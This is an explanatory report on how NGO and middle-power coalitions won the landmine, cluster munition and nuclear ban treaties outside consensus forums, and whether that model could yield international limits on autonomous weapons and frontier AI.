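# Humanitarian disarmament campaigns as a coalition model for international AI limits

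## Humanitarian disarmament, its treaties and the AI limits now proposed

Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, rather than to keep a military balance between states. It is usually dated from 1992, when a group of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Such campaigns, working with willing governments, have since won treaties that ban antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), and another that sets conditions on arms exports (2013). The United States and Russia belong to none of the four. Since 2013 campaigners have tried to apply the same method to weapons that select their own targets, and some people now want to extend it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) itself.

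Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a teaching unit for a European Union course on disarmament, traces humanitarian disarmament to a shift after the Cold War, when officials and scholars began to speak of the security of individuals, or "human security". In 1994 the UN Development Programme complained that disarmament had focused on high-technology weapons while small ones, including landmines, did much of the killing. The treaties that followed reflect this thinking. In the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty (1997), also called the Ottawa Treaty, the parties resolve to "put an end to the suffering and casualties caused by anti-personnel mines". They cite maimed children, stalled economies and refugees who cannot go home. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also include duties to clear contaminated land and help survivors.

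Cold War arms control, by contrast, aimed to prevent a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two states bargained over the numbers and types of weapons that each could hold. Each would accept a limit only if the other did too, and both wanted ways to detect cheating, since a secret advantage could upset the balance. The results were mixed even by arms control's own standards. World nuclear stocks peaked at some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and according to Petrova, the powers acquired more than half of them after arms control talks began in the early 1960s. The last agreement in this line, New START, expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly noted that this left US and Russian strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972 (UN News report carried by allAfrica, 2026).

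A humanitarian ban can begin with states that never had the weapon or can do without it, so a coalition can start one without the great powers. By contrast, an agreement to balance the arms of two rivals is worthless unless both join. NGOs supply the evidence and the public pressure, while a small core group of governments leads the process and drafts the texts with the NGOs. Most of these governments are middle powers, such as Canada, Norway, Austria and Mexico, which have diplomatic weight but lack the military or technological reach of the United States, China or Russia. Petrova adds that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns drew in the countries of the Global South where most of the victims lived.

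The landmine and cluster munition treaties have no verification system beyond members' annual reports on themselves. NGOs monitor compliance, which depends largely on their ability to name offenders publicly. The larger aim is to stigmatise the weapons, damaging the reputation of those who use, make or finance them, which can include states outside the treaties. Such light policing is tolerable for landmines because a state that hides a stock of them does not gain a decisive advantage over its neighbours. It is much riskier where a single cheat could gain a great deal.

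### How a treaty comes to bind

By signing a treaty, a state shows that it intends to join. Until it decides whether to ratify, it must only refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. It takes on the full obligations when it ratifies. To do this, its government, usually after a vote in parliament, deposits a formal instrument with the UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary for all four treaties. A state that did not sign in time can accede, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying but takes one step.

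Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The Marshall Islands signed the mine ban on 4 December 1997 and ratified it in March 2025, while Canada, Ireland and Mauritius did both on 3 December 1997, according to the UN Treaty Collection's entry for the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty must wait for it to enter into force, which requires a number of ratifications set in the treaty's text. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40, reached that number in September 1998 and took effect on 1 March 1999. Austria, Mauritius, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland declared that they would apply it provisionally in the meantime. States that join later have their own waiting period. Lebanon's cabinet approved accession in January 2026 and the government deposited its instrument on 1 May, so the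 treaty bound Lebanon from 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty also takes at least six months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and ceased to be members six months later. A state that is at war when the six months run out stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave while at war, and in July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

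None of this applies to states that never joined, because a treaty binds only its members, even when they are a majority of the world's governments. A partial treaty is one that major states concerned have not joined, and a holdout is a state that has the weapon or technology but stays out of the treaty. All three bans are partial treaties.

General rules of war, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, still bind every state, including holdouts, as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. These rules don't name particular weapons, and governments often disagree about how they apply to one. Petrova describes weapons treaties as a way of giving the rules content. A treaty rule can also become customary law over time. Several great powers failed to ratify some of the weapons treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries,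 but the provisions eventually bound states that hadn't joined. That took decades, and a state that objects openly from the start is generally not bound by a new customary rule.

Countries that join a treaty may interpret its obligations narrowly when their main ally has not joined. The Mine Ban Treaty permits no reservations and forbids members to assist anyone in a prohibited act. Yet Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Poland and the United Kingdom all attached declarations to their ratifications stating that taking part in joint operations with a non-member that uses mines would not, by itself, break the rule. Many of the governments that might lead on AI are allies of the United States and would face the same difficulty.

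### Where one state can block

The bans exist in their present form because the regular forums could not produce them. The two most important of these forums meet in Geneva.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a UN framework treaty with five protocols, each on one type of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. The United States, Russia and China are all members. The Conference on Disarmament is a standing negotiating body of 65 states, including every nuclear-armed one. It negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992 and has not agreed on a treaty since.

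Both work under a consensus rule. Instead of calling a vote, the chair asks whether there are objections, and a single objection from any state, large or small, blocks the decision. The rule covers agendas and negotiating mandates as well as final texts, so a government that dislikes a proposed treaty can prevent talks from opening without openly rejecting the treaty itself. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

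There is still a serious case for consensus. It keeps the powers that have the weapons in the negotiations, and they are more likely to obey rules they have agreed to. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and all three accepted the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. But a consensus rule cannot produce a strong text against the will of a state that wants to keep its weapon. The CCW talks of the mid-1990s brought only modest new limits on mines because the states that used them most would not agree to more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

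Willing states got around the consensus rule through a breakaway process, in which they started treaty negotiations outside the forum bound by that rule. Canada's Library of Parliament, which Global Rift cites, lists three pillars of the landmine ban: the decision to bypass the consensus forum, the partnership with NGOs, and the coalition of like-minded small and middle powers. Other governments did the same for cluster munitions. Supporters of the nuclear ban used the General Assembly, where a majority could open negotiations over the objections of the nuclear-armed states.

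### The four treaties and their members

Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), but notes that some are still in the process of joining. According to allAfrica, 75 are parties and 26 have only signed. Supporters like to point out that the 101 are a majority of the world's countries, but the treaty fully binds only the 75 parties, which are a minority.

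The United Nations entry for the Mine Ban Treaty lists 166 parties, but that total still includes five European states whose withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Subtracting them and adding Lebanon gives 162. The cluster munition ban had 111 parties in April 2025 (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2025), just after Lithuania became the first state to leave it. Vanuatu's accession that September raised the total to 112, and Mines Action Canada gave the same figure a year later.

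| Treaty | Adopted; in force | Campaign | Core group | What it prohibits or regulates | Members, late 2026 | Main holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997; 1999 | International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others | Bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines; members must destroy stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan; Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left |
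| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008; 2010 | Cluster Munition Coalition | Norway, Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | Bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Türkiye; Lithuania has left |
| TPNW | 2017; 2021 | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | Bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states; NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia also stay out |
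| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013; 2014 | Control Arms | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya, United Kingdom | Bans no weapon; members must assess arms exports and refuse those they know would serve genocide or other grave crimes | More than 110 | United States (signed, never ratified), Russia, India |

The landmine ban, which covers a cheap weapon that most armies could give up, has the most members. The nuclear ban has the fewest, and none of them has nuclear weapons. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that its members called on all other states to join when their first review conference closed on 4 December 2026. Geography also matters. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine, which all border Russia, were among the European states outside the cluster munition ban in April 2025. The Arms Trade Treaty differs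 from the bans. Its core group included the United Kingdom, a large arms exporter, and China joined it in 2020 but has joined none of the bans.

### Three kinds of AI limit

People who want international limits on AI often use the term "AI red lines" for international prohibitions on a specified AI use, behaviour or kind of development. The term covers proposals that have little in common except that they concern AI.

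Among the proposed AI limits, rules on autonomous weapons are the closest to the earlier treaties. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Much of the old coalition already works on the subject. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reviews the field's autumn meetings and covers both the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and a conference on cluster munitions in Laos. The Geneva talks take place in the CCW, under the consensus rule, and in November 2026 they failed to open treaty negotiations.

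Bans on particular uses of AI restrict what people do with the technology, mostly in civilian life, but not the technology itself. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has since February 2025 prohibited social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly for reasons unrelated to the original conduct. Twenty-seven states made this rule without the United States or China, and it applies to foreign companies that want to sell in the European market. However, it is the law of an existing union that can enforce it through courts and fines, which a coalition of willing states would not have. It also exempts military and national security uses.

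Limits on developing advanced AI would apply before anyone uses the system. They would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Of the proposed AI limits, these fit the humanitarian disarmament model least well. Companies in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all of the leading systems. The laws of war, which gave the landmine campaigners a legal starting point, do not cover a company that trains a model in peacetime. And the harm that most worries the statement's signatories has not happened yet, so no survivors can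 testify to it.

A treaty among countries that neither build frontier AI systems nor plan to would be easy to sign but would restrain nobody. To limit frontier AI, it would have to change what happens in the United States and China, whether through stigma, through access to markets and supplies, or by setting a standard that they later adopt. A treaty on autonomous weapons would depend somewhat less on the leading states. Dozens of countries could buy or build such weapons, and a treaty that kept most of them from doing so would achieve something even if the countries with the largest armies did not join.

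## How landmines and cluster munitions were banned without the objecting states

Campaigners and sympathetic governments first sought both bans through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the great powers, and left only after a CCW review conference failed to agree on a ban. Each time, one government then offered to host talks elsewhere and invited other states to finish a treaty by a fixed date. The landmine treaty was signed fourteen months after its host's offer, and the cluster munition treaty just over two years after.

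### The landmine campaign in Geneva, 1992 to 1996

Proposals to ban antipersonnel mines predated the campaign. In 1973 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gathered experts who found that some uses of the mines were indiscriminate, and small states such as Sweden wanted prohibitions. According to Erickson's *Changing History?*, the superpowers opposed them, and the major powers blamed the problem on guerrillas and poorly run armies. The only result was the CCW's original mine protocol of 1980, which prohibited indiscriminate use but left the weapon legal.

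Much of the evidence of harm came later, as aid organisations reached the minefields of Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. In October 1992 six NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines* lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. None came from the disarmament field. They asked for a total ban because clearance was slow and expensive, while a simple mine cost as little as three dollars.

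The campaign also shifted the burden of proof, so governments that wanted to keep their mines now had to show that the weapons were indispensable and did civilians no serious harm. Retired commanders helped by testifying that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Governments changed their policies one at a time. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and by that November Switzerland and Canada favoured an immediate worldwide ban.

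At the NGOs' urging, France had asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference closed on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol that outlawed undetectable mines and tightened the rules on self-neutralising mechanisms and on recording and marking minefields, but armies could still use other mines. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two ICRC delegates to the later treaty talks, reports that more than 40 states wanted a total ban by then. Under the consensus rule, they could not even get a ban onto the agenda.

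The time in Geneva was still useful. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that campaigners go to the CCW mainly to find allies among the diplomats, and much less to convince the states that hold the veto. The 1996 review conference fits her argument. Rutherford (1999) recounts in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that fourteen pro-ban governments began comparing positions there, and that Canada announced at its close that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later that year.

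### Canada's invitation and Austria's drafts

Fifty states, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, took full part in the Ottawa conference of 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 observed. The participants agreed that antipersonnel mines should be eliminated, but not on when. The United States opposed any deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the conference by inviting every government to sign a treaty in Ottawa before the end of 1997.

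The ICRC's president, the UN secretary-general and the ICBL backed Axworthy at once, but the governments had not expected his invitation. Testifying a year later at the House of Commons of Canada's *FAIT Committee Meeting* (1997), Jody Williams, the ICBL's coordinator, recalled "the look of shock" on officials' faces. She added that Canada had been prepared to sign with however many states turned up, even one. Much of the invitation's force came from this commitment, because no government could stop the treaty by staying away and each had to decide whether to join.

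Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, for a US-sponsored resolution urging states to negotiate a ban. Experts from 111 governments reviewed the Austrian text in Vienna in February 1997. A core group with members from several regions met informally between the large conferences to steer the process. Austria produced two more drafts before the final negotiation, and the main changes were a stricter definition and a looser timetable.

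| Issue | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an antipersonnel mine | A mine "primarily designed" to explode near or under a person, as in the CCW protocol | "Primarily" removed; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices exempt | As in the second draft, with a fuller definition of the devices |
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible one-year deferral | Three years | Four years |
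| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible two more | Ten years for minefields; no fixed deadline elsewhere | Ten years for all mined areas, with renewable extensions of up to ten years |

The ICRC had worried most about the word "primarily", because a government could use it to keep a mine by claiming that the mine had some other main purpose, however many people it killed. Opinion in Vienna was about evenly divided on removing the word, but the states most active in the process came to support its removal over the following months. The looser deadlines were a concession to heavily mined countries, which might otherwise have stayed out for fear of breaking the treaty as soon as they joined.

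The ban's supporters disagreed about verification. Germany wanted something close to real inspections and hosted a meeting on the subject in Bonn, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. The ICRC asked governments not to let the question hold up the prohibition. Besides the annual reports, governments added only a procedure that lets members vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of breaking the ban. According to Rutherford, keeping verification light was tactical, because fear of meddlesome inspections might have put off states whose signatures the coalition needed as a counterweight to the major powers.

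In June 1997 Belgium hosted a conference in Brussels, where 97 of the 156 states attending backed a declaration that endorsed a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stocks and international help with clearance. They also agreed to send Austria's draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo and to sign the resulting treaty in Ottawa by the end of the year. The organisers had thought that 45 states would be enough for credibility, according to the Belgian report in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997). Norway's rules for Oslo allowed only states that had formally backed the declaration to vote. Other states would attend as observers, along with the ICRC and the ICBL.

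### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The United States was not among the 97. It had preferred the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were members, but that body could not agree to start talks. On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, the United States announced that it would negotiate there after all. This formally placed it among the states committed to a comprehensive ban, but it also brought a list of proposed changes.

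Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, and Rutherford together record five U.S. demands. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, a definition that would leave some of its anti-tank systems legal, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. It also wanted a delay, either until a majority of mine producers and users had ratified the treaty or through a nine-year deferral of parts of it.

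The definition was the most technical of these. Some American anti-tank systems scattered anti-tank and antipersonnel mines together. The draft allowed an anti-tank mine to have an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine, if the device was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. American negotiators proposed adding "or near", so that a separate antipersonnel mine lying beside an anti-tank mine would count as its anti-handling device. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a report from the conference (Velin, 1997).

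Any change to the draft needed the support of two thirds of the participating delegations. Velin counts 90 full participants, so if all of them voted, 60 would have to agree and 31 could stop an amendment. African states made up about a third of the participants and included heavily mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique. In May, 25 African governments had committed to signing the treaty. The African states opposed exceptions as a bloc and needed only a few allies to defeat any concession to Washington. Australia, Germany, Spain and Japan were open to some of the American requests, but they were far too few to pass an amendment.

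During the conference, the United States dropped the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year deferral that would have let it keep mines there, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The treaty already allowed ten years for clearance, so full compliance might have taken up to 19 years, as The Spokesman-Review pointed out. On 16 September the American delegation asked for a 24-hour pause, and the plenary granted it, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Bill Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced even that. On 17 September the head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, said he had found no support, RFE/RL (1997)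 reported, and the United States withdrew. The conference agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it the next.

Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, gave the American case within hours. He said that 37,000 American troops in Korea and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that the mines there were not the ones maiming children, because they lay in marked fields along a border zone with no villages. He also objected that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not America's, and that the states most responsible for making and selling mines had not come to Oslo.

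The complaint about anti-tank mines had some merit, because the exemption suited designs that other armies used. But the weapons did differ, since an anti-handling device goes off when someone disturbs the mine it protects, while an antipersonnel mine nearby goes off when anyone steps on it. Several states insisted that the ban should also cover anti-handling devices that a mere touch would set off.

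The conference had broader reasons to refuse the American changes. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the supporters of a ban in the US Congress, argued that a treaty which works by stigmatising a weapon cannot set different standards for different countries. Venezuela also wanted an exception, which would let it use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and ICBL members feared that the American changes would encourage more such requests. Delegates told Velin that weakening the text for the United States would still not bring in Russia or China. A concession could therefore gain at most one more signature, and close observers doubted that Washington was ready to sign.

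In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. It took effect in March 1999, which Rutherford calls the fastest entry into force of any major treaty. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect, a number reached by compromise. The ICRC had pointed out that the Geneva Conventions needed only two, while some governments wanted more than 40 because of what they were giving up. If the conference had accepted the American idea of waiting for most producers and users to join, the holdouts could have kept the treaty from taking effect.

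### Cluster munitions, from Geneva to Dublin

A cluster munition scatters small explosives called submunitions, many of which fail to explode on landing and lie in fields and gardens like landmines. Seven states, led by Sweden, proposed a ban in 1974, but the proposal had only thirteen supporters by 1976. The ICBL left cluster munitions out of its campaign in the 1990s because it feared losing governments' support for a landmine ban. After NATO used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Russia used them in Chechnya, NGOs returned to the issue and formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. By then, at least 34 countries had produced the weapon and at least 77 had stocks, according to Erickson.

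Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 gave the campaign against them an opportunity. That November, a group of states asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the conference agreed only to more expert discussion. Norway immediately announced that it would start talks outside the CCW. In Carpenter's account, both the landmine and cluster munition campaigns left the CCW after a single failed review conference.

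The cluster munitions process followed the Ottawa design closely. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments that met in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Larger conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. States that wanted a vote in the final negotiation had to endorse a declaration, as they had in Brussels. Ireland hosted that negotiation in Dublin in May 2008, again under a two-thirds voting rule that the chair never had to use. The United States, Russia and China stayed away. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the text, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. It took effect in August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

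The Oslo process started with a less definite goal than Ottawa's, and this shaped the result. The states in the Ottawa process had agreed from the start to ban landmines as a whole category of weapon. In Oslo, governments agreed to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" without specifying which ones did. Some had modern versions that they hoped to keep. Although all the governments had accepted the goal, they still had to negotiate which munitions it covered.

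### Which weapons fall outside the cluster munition ban

Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions starts broadly. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition for dispersing or releasing explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The article then leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those that serve only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. The difficult part was a further exclusion for weapons that release explosive submunitions but, in the drafters' view, avoid the harm. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

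- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not explode;
- each has an electronic feature that makes it inoperable if that mechanism fails, for example when its battery runs down.

The limits on number and weight prevent a weapon from covering a wide area with small bombs. The targeting condition requires each submunition to detect a specific target, such as an armoured vehicle, rather than explode wherever it lands. The two electronic conditions address unexploded submunitions left on the ground. Because a weapon must meet all five conditions, an army can't make an old design legal by improving one feature.

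| Weapon | Submunitions | Approximate weight of each | Seeks a single target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British artillery shell with M85 submunitions | 49 | 0.3 kg | No | Banned |
| British CRV-7 rocket with M73 submunitions | 9 | 1.2 kg | No | Banned |
| American CBU-105 bomb | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Banned |
| German SMArt 155 artillery shell | 2 | More than 4 kg | Yes | Outside the ban |
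| Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Outside the ban |

Germany, France and Sweden wanted this kind of exclusion because their firms made the two anti-tank shells that qualify for it. The United Kingdom hoped to keep both of its weapons listed in the table. A rule based only on the number of submunitions would have allowed one of them, a rocket that carried nine. The other, the M85, had a self-destruct mechanism, and its defenders said that only about one in a hundred failed. Norwegian and British specialists who examined strike sites in Lebanon put the failure rate nearer one in ten, which greatly weakened the case for exempting weapons based on test results. The British government gave up both weapons in the last week of the Dublin talks.

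The United States and other sceptical states had argued in the CCW for technical fixes instead of a ban. Erickson reads the definition as a concession to that kind of resistance, because it kept the ban absolute but made the banned category narrow enough for some influential states to accept it and develop "smarter" weapons outside it. This explains well why Germany, France and Sweden accepted the ban, but less about the main holdouts. The American bomb in the table fails both the number and weight tests, and the United States did not join. The coalition made concessions to hesitant governments inside the process, including a clause on joint operations with non-members, and those governments signed.

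Supporters could reply that the exclusion was no loophole, because a shell with two target-seeking submunitions does not cause the harms that made cluster munitions objectionable. This is reasonable for the shells that existed in 2008, but it assumes that their electronics work as well in war as in tests, and the M85 had just performed much worse in war than in tests.

### Which parts of the design were necessary

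*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) names four features that set the cluster munition process apart from the CCW: a shared goal before negotiations began, a deadline, voting, and the presence of civil society. It recommends the same features for autonomous weapons. The landmine process also had all four, and both processes had a core group from several regions and a government willing to host. Because both succeeded with the same features, these two cases alone cannot show which features mattered, but other cases and some details of the talks help.

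Escaping the veto that a consensus rule gives every state looks closest to indispensable. The 1996 CCW conference and the 1997 Oslo conference both dealt with landmines, sixteen months apart and with many of the same governments. The CCW conference required consensus and produced a weak protocol. At Oslo, delegates proposed at least 57 amendments and never voted on any, because the chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could judge where the majority lay and move on. Rutherford thinks the possibility of a vote deterred states from proposing changes to the core of the ban, because they first had to find many others to support them. The comparison is imperfect, since Russia, China and India took a full part in the CCW talks but were at most observers in Oslo.

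The coalition needed enough votes to benefit from the voting rule, so its regional spread mattered. A coalition of only Canada, Norway and a few other Western governments would have been vulnerable at Oslo to pressure from their ally, the United States. The African states were harder to move, and they could say that their own people were stepping on the mines. Selebi complained that American television covered the world "as if it has one capital". The conference's vice-presidents came from Belgium, Burkina Faso, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and Zimbabwe.

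Despite its reputation, the requirement that states accept the goal before joining the talks did not keep opponents out. The United States took part in Oslo while asking for exceptions that would have severely weakened the ban, and Venezuela had signed the Brussels Declaration. The requirement did settle the starting point, so any state that wanted an exception had to argue against a text the participants had already committed to. It settled less in the cluster munition talks, where the goal itself was vague.

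The deadline sped up the landmine treaty and may have brought in more states. Rutherford credits it with forcing governments to declare their positions sooner, which drew in others who did not want to be left behind. Italian NGOs used it to push Italy, then one of the leading mine producers, into joining rather than deliberating further. But a deadline does not help if a single state can still block agreement. The CCW review also had a closing date, and as it approached, the states that wanted stronger limits had to accept what the others would agree to.

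NGOs had unusual access at Oslo. The ICBL attended the conference as an observer, and at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) had an NGO representative on their delegations. At the ICBL's suggestion, the treaty calls for helping survivors return to social and economic life, in addition to medical care. The campaign did not win other demands, such as a fixed limit on the number of mines that armies may keep for training. The ICBL's access seems to have done more to improve the treaty than to make it possible.

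An older precedent supports that reading. Rutherford compares Ottawa with the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which in under three months banned expanding bullets, the use of asphyxiating gas, and the dropping of explosives from balloons. The conference decided by majority and had no verification. Britain and the United States both opposed the ban on expanding bullets. Peace societies had petitioned for the conference and public opinion put pressure on the delegates, but governments did the negotiating. The parallel is limited because the Tsar of Russia called the 1899 conference, giving it a great power's authority, which the middle powers behind Ottawa had to build for themselves.

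The other parts of the design depended on a host government, because NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference. Carpenter stresses that a breakaway process needs a state prepared to lead it and pay for it. Canada did this for landmines, and Norway and Ireland did it for cluster munitions.

### Did the NGOs cause the bans?

NGOs have a strong claim to having put landmines on the international agenda. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, argues that they did so and then changed how governments understood mines, from an ordinary weapon to a humanitarian problem. Before 1992, few people in power were interested. Most writing on the legality of mines came after the ICBL's founding, and as late as 1994 no state disputed that they were legal. Rutherford lost both legs after a mine explosion in Somalia and campaigned for the ban, so he is not a detached observer. But the order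 of events supports his argument, since Belgium's law and Canada's change of position both followed years of NGO pressure.

The order of events also shows the limits of the NGOs' power. They had a campaign, evidence and public sympathy from 1992, but by May 1996 they had won only an amended protocol. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Axworthy, set a date for a treaty, and within another fourteen months they had one. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, who helped to run the ICBL, told the Canadian parliamentary committee that without Canada's challenge, and the diplomatic effort that followed, "it would not have happened". Williams told the same hearing that the treaty happened because civil society had mobilised. Goose was thanking the hosts, and Axworthy had credited the NGOs, so none of this testimony is strong evidence of how much each side contributed. The two claims are compatible,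 because the campaign created the demand for a ban and Canada turned that demand into a negotiation.

Erickson argues that the end of the Cold War gave small states and NGOs room to act. In her account, the superpowers had set the arms control agenda until then, and smaller states had mostly accepted it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nobody knew what the main threats would be or who would lead. Her best evidence is that in the 1970s, Sweden and others proposed restrictions on the same weapons, and superpower opposition defeated them. But by 1997 there was also a large NGO campaign and good data on civilian casualties, both of which were missing in the 1970s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Cold War's end.

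The cluster munition treaty is a better test of whether the method depended on the openness of the early 1990s. It came after the September 2001 attacks, when by Erickson's account the great powers had grown more protective of their weapons. The process still succeeded, but with a narrower definition and fewer members. Erickson attributes these limits to the harder political climate, though they could equally result from armies valuing cluster munitions more than mines. Either way, the coalition was able to repeat the method outside the unusual decade that produced it.

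Some of what helped in 1997 was specific to landmines or was luck. Erickson notes that mine producers did not resist the ban, because clearing mines promised more profit than selling them, and that the opposing powers did not care enough about the weapon to fight the process hard. Princess Diana, the world's best-known campaigner against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Maslen and Herby list the press attention that followed among the reasons the conference succeeded. A later coalition can copy the voting rule and the deadline, but it cannot count on opponents underestimating it. The United States assumed for most of the fourteen months that an arms control negotiation it did not lead would fail, and by the time it arrived in Oslo the text was nearly finished.

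## The nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined

The nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) binds no state that has nuclear weapons, whereas the landmine and cluster munition bans bound many states that had the weapons they prohibited, including Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The TPNW's supporters knew from the start that none of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) was likely to join. They went ahead because they thought a ban could weaken those states' position from outside. This makes the TPNW the closest precedent for a treaty on frontier AI.

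### From a doctors' campaign to a vote in New York

The nuclear ban campaign began among doctors. In 2005 Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and former co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), proposed copying the landmine campaign. IPPNW's Australian members launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne in 2007.

At first ICAN asked for a comprehensive convention under which nuclear-armed states would dismantle their arsenals in verified stages. Such a treaty could work only with those states, and they would not negotiate one. Within about five years the campaigners were instead asking for a simpler treaty, a prohibition that other states could adopt without them. The details of dismantling could wait until a nuclear-armed state wanted to join.

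The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. An opening for a ban came at a 2010 review of the treaty, when the members, including the five nuclear powers, jointly expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use. Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference on those consequences.

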